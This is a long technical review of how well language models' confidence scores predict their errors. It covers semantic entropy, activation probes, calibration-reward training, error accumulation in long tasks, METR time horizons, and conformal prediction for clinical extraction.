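Semantic entropy extends agreement to answers with different wordings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, plausible answers that a model has made up. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, describe the procedure. The operator samples several answers and a second model sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Paris" implies "a city in France", for instance, but the reverse is false, so they go into separate groups. The score is the entropy of the groups:

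$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the samples in group $k$. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1,

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For ten samples, it ranges from 0 when all agree to 2.30 when all differ. Low entropy means high confidence, so the operator accepts answers whose entropy is below a threshold. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. Groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same 60% agreement as groups of 6, 3 and 1, but their entropy is 1.23 rather than 0.90.

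Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and the second model may have to compare up to 45 pairs. Semantic entropy also has the same main weakness as agreement, since a wrong answer repeated ten times has an entropy of zero. Ji and colleagues point out that "I don't know" repeated ten times also has an entropy of zero. The operator therefore has to filter out refusals first.

Results vary widely between models and question sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ji and colleagues measured an AUROC for detecting hallucinations of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. For Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA, it was 0.53, barely above chance. The phrasing of those PopQA answers predicted hallucinations much better. Another model rated how much doubt each answer expressed, with "maybe Bournemouth" counted as more doubtful than "Bournemouth", and its ratings reached an AUROC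 of 0.76.

A model can also answer a question confidently and correctly, then get it wrong when misleading context is added. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to these questions, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In their fuller tests, this context included wrong answers from other participants in a discussion.

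Xu and colleagues propose also testing the model on about eight facts related to each answer. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. Among answers with perfect agreement, pressure from other participants lowered accuracy by 17.6 points for the 35% with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. The score helps, but many of the highest-scoring answers still changed. Operators whose systems add retrieved documents to the prompt should include those documents when computing semantic entropy.

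### A classifier on the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A simple classifier, often called a probe, can turn the activations at one point into a confidence score:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, perhaps at the last token of the answer, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit graded answers. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation. It requires access to the model's internal state, which suppliers of closed models don't give, and it may fit the training questions better than later ones. The best score in Alves and Vermeersch's tests came from this kind of probe, but it lost two-thirds of its coverage on unfamiliar questions.

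A probe may improve on stated confidence only in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared the two on a small model that predicts events. The AUROCs were almost identical (0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence), but the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time. Instead of training a probe on graded answers, an operator could use the same answers to rescale the stated confidence. Rescaling would not help on questions from one unfamiliar news source, where the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587.

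Probes can also replace compute-intensive sampling. Ji and colleagues trained one to predict semantic entropy from the question alone. Their hallucination detector combines entropy with expressed doubt. When it used predicted values instead of measured ones, its AUROC fell only slightly on PopQA (from 0.76 to 0.75), but more on TriviaQA (from 0.80 to 0.74) and NQ-Open (from 0.66 to 0.57).

### Is stated confidence still too high?

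Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The models were right 79% of the time, while their stated confidence averaged 88%.

The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law-school admission test, and most were underconfident on easy science questions, a difference that the average hides. Psychologists find the same pattern in people. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probability from American life tables. For the one-year margin, average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering had a calibration error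 of 0.037 on these questions, compared with 0.150 for the other models.

A simple explanation is that stated confidence falls as questions get harder, but not by enough. If so, an automated system that uses a threshold chosen on easy questions will accept too many wrong answers on harder ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models, several of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were unknowable without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

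That baseline is easy for an accurate model to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score of 0.103 is better than that, but by a smaller margin than it beats random guessing.

Other results from the autumn of 2026 are less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions that required research. The models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers, and less than 50 for only 9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated a confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

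*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a writer by age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The level of confidence depended mainly on which model gave it. The task is unusual, so the result may not carry over to factual questions, but it is clearly unsafe to reuse one supplier's confidence threshold on another supplier's model. Stated confidence is still too high in many current models, though it has become much more accurate in a few.

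### Where the inflation comes from

Models are overconfident partly because of how they are trained. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that models are generally well calibrated after their initial training on text, and that later training makes their calibration worse. It also cites a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Language models trained on these scores therefore learn to sound confident.

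The type of later training affects a model's calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B became well calibrated when it learned to imitate correct answers, but its calibration got worse under two methods that optimise rewards or preferences. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reward-based training made models 3% more accurate on average than imitation did, but left most of their confidence values close to 1.

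Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the models. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two three-billion-parameter models for an answer and then for a confidence score. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one and left the rest of the text unchanged. In some cases, the model's preference for a high score then dropped sharply, which means it had favoured its own wrong answer over the correct one.

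They traced this preference to a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Most of these components recurred across three sets of questions. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections inside each model removed 74% to 79% of the preference in those cases. The components responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

Editing the components while the model states its confidence makes that confidence more realistic. On PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at one editing strength and to 0.020 at a slightly higher one. But the Brier score worsened between those two settings, from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers were the same, the stronger edit probably brought average confidence closer to average accuracy by giving right and wrong answers more similar scores. An operator choosing what to automate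 would prefer the weaker edit.

Asking a model for a numeric score may make it more overconfident. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories about hidden objects. In 300 of them, the clues left more than one possible location. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these when it could write "might", in 27% when it could write "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

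Certainty appeared to be the model's internal default, and a small set of features had to become active to override it. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the first format and 30 of 82 in the second, but only 1 of 241 in the numerical format. The experiment used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and larger models may behave differently.

These models seem to contain better information than the confidence scores they state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a model computes its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. According to the summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model computes confidence as it answers and retrieves it later, and this stored value accounts for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't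 explain.

The problem may lie in turning that information into a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes that predicted both Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy and its stated confidence from its activations, but the two signals had almost unrelated directions. Training can bring stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

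### Asking about effort or ability instead

Operators of closed models can't edit components or train probes, but they can ask a model about more than its confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 in seven ways. Besides confidence, the ratings covered effort, ability, understanding and more emotional qualities such as pleasantness.

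Ratings of ability and effort (reverse-scored) often predicted errors better than ratings of confidence. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average. This probably overstates what an operator would gain, because the researchers picked the best rating using the same results that they used to measure the improvement. Better confidence prompts can also close the gap. OpenAI's model reached an AUROC of 0.89 with either the ability rating or the method that asks for several guesses.

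Effort was most useful for tasks that need reasoning. On tasks that mainly require recall, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, perhaps because a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one. For short factual questions, ability is worth testing alongside confidence, but effort is less promising.

The ratings can also help a model decide whether to answer. On the harder tasks, Claude was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could choose which questions to answer, its accuracy on those it answered was 35.2% if it first considered its confidence and 39.4% if it first considered the effort required. Gemini's accuracy barely changed under any of the instructions, from 52.4% to at most 53.2%, although its ratings did help predict which answers would be wrong. An operator may therefore do better to collect the ratings and set the threshold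 separately than to let the model decide when to abstain.

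## Reasoning models on professional questions and long tasks

Professional questions usually require more than recall. A lawyer has to apply a rule to a set of facts, and an analyst has to find the right figures in a report before calculating anything. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are often better at such questions, but it is harder to give their answers a confidence score. The chain can run to thousands of tokens, so generating several to see how often the answers agree takes a lot of compute. Token probability is also a less reliable score for these models, because a model typically settles on an answer during its working, which inflates the probability of the final answer's tokens (Damani, Puri and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025).

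### A benchmark in medicine, finance and law

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares more than ten ways of scoring confidence in these long answers. It uses six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Magistral Small, EXAONE Deep 32B and QwQ-32B.

The 51,951 test questions include 6,150 from Indian medical entrance examinations (MedMCQA), 1,138 on financial data (FinQA) and 21,167 on law (LegalBench). The rest cover mathematics and general reasoning. The researchers trained the estimators on 10,000 questions from ten other collections, so the results show how well the scores work on new questions in broadly the same fields. A program graded the multiple-choice answers by matching text, and another language model, GPT-5-nano, graded the open-ended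 ones.

Many of the estimators divide the chain of reasoning into stages, which begin where the wording suggests a change of direction, such as a correction. These are the main results, averaged over the six models and six test sets:

| Estimator | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| PHSV | Activations, one stage at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |
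| TLCC | Token probabilities, summarised by stage | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| SFHS-Conv | Activations from all stages in sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| GNN-SB-GCN | Activations, with each stage linked to the next | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| GNN-SR-Transformer | Activations, with many more links between stages | 0.656 | 0.175 |
| ETTIN | The full text of the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The full text and its division into stages | 0.670 | 0.148 |

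ETTIN has the best AUROC and ETTIN-HGA the best calibration error, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. These two estimators provide little evidence for it. ETTIN-HGA's AUROC is only 0.002 below ETTIN's, while each estimator's AUROC typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 from one model to another. An operator could therefore choose ETTIN-HGA for its better calibration and lose almost no discrimination.

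The larger problem is that even the best results are poor. With an AUROC of 0.672, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in about a third of pairs. If a model is right on 70% of its questions, and the scores of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, coverage at this AUROC would be about 6% for a 90% accuracy target and 0.2% for a 95% target. Real scores won't follow that pattern exactly. ETTIN also classed only 29% of the benchmark's wrong answers as wrong, which is just as discouraging.

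Stated confidence had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that matters for automation, at 0.696 compared with 0.680 for ETTIN. Its highest scores may therefore be more useful than its AUROC suggests. But the difference is much smaller than the variation between models, and stated confidence was by far the worst calibrated.

Confidence estimation was especially difficult in medicine. On MedMCQA, nearly every estimator produced an almost flat calibration curve, so answers with high scores were right about as often as answers with low ones. A hospital that relied on the average results would therefore expect too much of the scores.

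More elaborate estimators didn't reliably help. GNN-SR-Transformer had about the same AUROC as the much simpler SFHS-Conv and a higher calibration error. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the activations at each stage don't contain enough information about whether the answer is right. They left out agreement because of the computation it requires, and they limited each output to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the benchmark doesn't establish how well the outputs of those larger models can be scored.

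Larger commercial models have had similar trouble with medical questions, at least when asked to state their confidence as a number. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini et al., 2025) tested 48 models released up to 2024 on 300 specialist examination questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had the best AUROC, 0.626. The related o1-preview had the best Brier score, 0.157, and answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. It would have had a lower (better) score of 0.150 if it had stated a confidence of 0.816 every time, so its good result came from its accuracy rather than from any skill at recognising its mistakes.

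### When the right answer is missing

Unlike an examination question, a real case may have no right answer among the options being considered. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from MedMCQA to test how five models behave when none of the options is correct.

The first experiment left the questions intact and added warnings, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The warnings made little difference. GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.6% and its average confidence from 0.81 to 0.80. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was right about half the time with or without the warning, and its confidence stayed above 0.97. Steady accuracy was to be expected, since the clinical details hadn't changed. GPT-5's confidence was already close to its accuracy, so there was no strong reason for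 it to fall. But the warnings should have lowered the overconfident models' confidence more.

In the main test, the researchers removed the correct option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. The clinical details stayed the same, although the paper's subtitle refers to missing clinical information. Choosing the new option counted as correct, and a confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence above about 0.8:

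| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 22.2% | 82.8% |
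| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 49.8% | 76.0% |

Accuracy collapsed in every model, while confidence fell modestly in three and rose in the other two. (Llama's row is unreliable, because the paper also gives its overall error rate after the change as 79.8%, which is lower than its rate of confident errors.)

GPT-5 chose the new option half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence scores would have been more useful. About 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's, so an acceptance threshold of 0.8 would have sent roughly three-quarters of GPT-5's errors to a reviewer. A model can decline to answer less often and still have lower scores on its wrong answers, and an operator who uses a threshold depends mainly on the scores.

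The test probably exaggerates how often models fail to abstain. The case still contained everything needed to work out the right answer, so "insufficient information" was not quite true, and a model that knew the answer had no accurate option to choose. "None of these" would have been a fairer replacement. Removing a laboratory result or part of the patient's history would better resemble the missing information that doctors face.

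### Training a model to state honest probabilities

Overconfidence has an obvious source in the usual way of training reasoning models, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. The reward is

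$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81.

To see why this favours honest probabilities, suppose that an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Averaged over the two possible results, the reward is

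$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so a model that states a confidence above or below $p$ lowers its average reward. At $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns 0.20. When $q$ equals $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

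Both terms are necessary, because with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect reward by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. A logarithmic penalty would also reward calibrated confidence, but it can be so large that a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward than an answer that may be right. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would get $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

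Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

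| Confidence score | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, unfamiliar questions | ECE, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence after ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer's token probability after ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier after ordinary training | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
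| Stated confidence after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLCR model was slightly less accurate than the ordinarily trained model on similar questions (62.1% against 63.0%) and more accurate on unfamiliar ones (56.2% against 53.9%). Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

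On familiar questions, RLCR is less useful to an operator than its calibration error suggests, because token probability ranked the answers slightly better and an operator with graded answers could rescale it to improve its calibration. RLCR's main advantage is on unfamiliar questions, where it kept an AUROC of 0.68 while the alternatives fell to 0.60 or below.

Calibration carried over less well. The error of 0.21 was less than half that of ordinary training, but stated confidence was still wrong by about 21 percentage points on average, far too much for anyone to take a score of 0.95 at face value. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar questions is often still high, and that the trained model may give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

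Other tests show the same decline. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports a separate test that used only the Brier term as the reward. Calibration error was about 0.16 on the kinds of factual question used in training and 0.33 on school mathematics problems. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

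### How errors accumulate over many steps

A model working through a long task, such as reconciling a set of accounts, has many chances to go wrong. If each step is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent and never corrected, the probability of completing $n$ steps without an error is $p^n$. With 99% accuracy per step, the model has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To have a 95% chance of completing 50 steps, it needs an accuracy of $0.95^{1/50}$, or about 99.9%, on each step.

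Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model can complete with a success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

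Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on an ordinary test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Requiring the model to succeed 95% of the time instead of 50% cuts the feasible task length by a factor of about fourteen.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models answered without written reasoning, even the best one's chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

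Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns, even when they only had to update the previous total correctly. Larger models did better with long records but not with records full of errors. Errors were therefore not independent, so the simple formula overestimated how well the models would do.

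Reasoning removed this effect. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. Adding numbers from a list is much easier than professional work, where each step may require judgement.

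### Checking and recovery

The formula also assumes that a single error ruins the task. Suppose instead that a check after each step catches a share $c$ of the errors, and that someone always repairs the errors it catches. Accuracy per step then rises to

$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-c)$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a check that catches 90% of errors, $p'$ is 99.9%. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the chance of completing 50 reaches the 95% target. Such a check can therefore improve the chance of success as much as a tenfold reduction in the model's own error rate.

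A confidence score can act as the check if a person reviews every step that scores below the threshold, but the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the score. If the score flagged only 29% of errors, the share of wrong answers that ETTIN detected in the benchmark, the chance of completing 100 steps would rise only to 49%.

Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their answers did not fully stop earlier errors from causing later ones. An outside check, such as comparing a column of figures with its total, is more dependable than self-checking. Checks also need to come before any action the model can't undo, such as sending a payment, whereas a faulty draft can be rewritten later.

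### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models handle longer tasks. It gives them more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people take. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

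The chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 16 hours or more at 50% success, but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. GPT-5's original estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures relayed by the forum user tdko.

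For both models, the 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. It would be about a third if every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal error. The ratio is probably lower because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a confidence score could identify the first group in advance, an operator could automate those tasks and leave the others to people, even though the average success rate is far too low to automate them all.

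Accuracy targets for unreviewed work are usually well above 80%. A rough extrapolation of METR's type of curve to 95% success gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-5 and less than half an hour for Mythos Preview. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

The published horizons are uncertain. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate of growth is much more stable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of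 human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work required judgement. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

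Everyday work may be harder still, because most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people, whereas METR's main tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

Some large jobs avoid accumulating errors because their parts are independent. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same reasoning applies to copying facts from a thousand documents. One wrong entry doesn't affect the next, so an operator can score each entry separately.

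## Extracting facts from drug labels, radiology reports and assay records

Extraction turns prose into database entries, such as the conditions a drug treats or the findings in an X-ray report. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) tested whether confidence scores could show which entries need a reviewer.

GPT-4.1 extracted 128,906 entities, such as drug names, conditions and side effects, from 1,000 American labels for asthma drugs. These labels are standardised documents that describe a medicine's uses and risks. In a second test, GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick extracted findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. The models had to pick out the exact words and mark each item as a part of the body or as an observation that was definitely present, definitely absent or uncertain.

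### Who judged the answers

For the drug labels, another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each entity with the label's text and scored it from 0 (unsupported) to 3 (fully verified). Only a 3 counted as correct, and 97.7% of the entities got one. That leaves about 3,000 wrong entities, or three per label.

GPT-5-mini comes from the same company as GPT-4.1 and may misread some passages in the same way. If it misjudged even 1% of the entities, about 1,300 verdicts would be wrong, which is a lot compared with 3,000 errors.

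For the X-ray reports, Shrestha and Kim counted an extracted entity as correct only if its words and category both exactly matched physicians' annotations. GPT-4.1 was right on 79.8% of the entities it extracted and Llama on 86.5%. Some of the errors may only be disagreements about where a phrase begins or ends.

The models also omitted entities that the physicians had annotated. GPT-4.1 failed to match 14% of them and Llama 18%. A confidence score can't flag an omission, because there is no output to score. The 97.7% figure doesn't count omissions either, because GPT-5-mini judged only what GPT-4.1 had extracted.

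### Too little confidence on labels, too much on X-ray reports

Each entity's confidence score was its length-normalised token probability. GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels, where its scores were lower than its accuracy. On the X-ray reports both models were overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.147 for GPT-4.1 and 0.085 for Llama. Calibration was worst on uncertain observations, with errors of 0.525 for GPT-4.1 and 0.396 for Llama. For example, a model might mark a finding as definitely present when the report says it "cannot be excluded".

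Shrestha and Kim attribute the reversal to the documents, since drug labels follow a standard format and radiologists write in terse shorthand. Difficulty may explain it better. GPT-4.1 was overconfident on the section on use in children, where only 74.3% of entities were correct, although that section is part of the same standardised labels. In the section on adverse reactions, 98.7% were correct, so average confidence could not have been more than 1.3 points too high. This fits the difference between hard and easy questions that Michael and colleagues found. The strict grading of the X-ray reports may also have made the models look more overconfident.

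### Conformal prediction, step by step

If the scores err in different directions on different documents, a threshold of 0.95 has no fixed meaning. Conformal prediction gets around this by setting the threshold from graded examples. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure for a model that gives a probability to every possible label:

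1. Hold out $n$ labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each, which measures how badly the model's output fits the right answer. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the corrected quantile, $\hat{q}$.
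4. For each new case, keep every label whose nonconformity score is at most $\hat{q}$. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

An operator can then accept a case if its set contains exactly one label and send the others to a reviewer.

Suppose a model marks findings as present, absent or uncertain, and its nonconformity scores on ten held-out findings are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is $11 \times 0.9 = 9.9$, which rounds up to 10, so $\hat{q}$ is the tenth-smallest score, 0.70, and the operator keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives a new finding 0.90 for present, 0.07 for uncertain and 0.03 for absent, only "present" remains and the operator accepts it. If the probabilities are instead 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, both "present" and "uncertain" remain, so the finding goes to a reviewer.

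The correction matters because the new finding is an eleventh case. If it comes from the same source as the other ten, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so it will be no higher than the largest held-out score 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. An uncorrected 90% quantile would be the ninth score, 0.40, and the new score would be no higher than that only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. With fewer than nine held-out examples, no held-out score is high enough for a 90% guarantee, and the operator would have to keep every label.

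### What the guarantee covers

In general, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the correct label}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The lower bound holds however bad the model is, although a bad score produces large sets and a lot of review. (The upper bound also requires a rule for breaking ties.)

The probability is an average over new cases and over all the held-out samples the operator might have drawn, but an operator has only one such sample, which may be unrepresentative. With ten held-out examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, there is an 11% chance that the sets will contain the correct label less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 examples, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, the sets typically contain the correct label between 88% and 92% of the time.

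A guarantee that holds on average may also fail for a particular case or subgroup. In their illustration, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the correct answer for group A and never do for group B, the 90% guarantee still holds. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this, but only for groups that the operator has identified in advance and has enough examples of. No method can guarantee the same rate for every possible case without further assumptions.

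The guarantee covers all the prediction sets, but an operator automating the work accepts only those with one label, and these may be correct less often than the guaranteed rate. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sets contain the correct label, as guaranteed, and that 700 have a single label. If all 100 failures are among those 700, the accepted outputs are about 86% accurate.

Researchers have adapted the method to outputs other than labels. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that removes individual claims from a long answer if their uncertainty is above a threshold, with a guarantee that also holds only on average.

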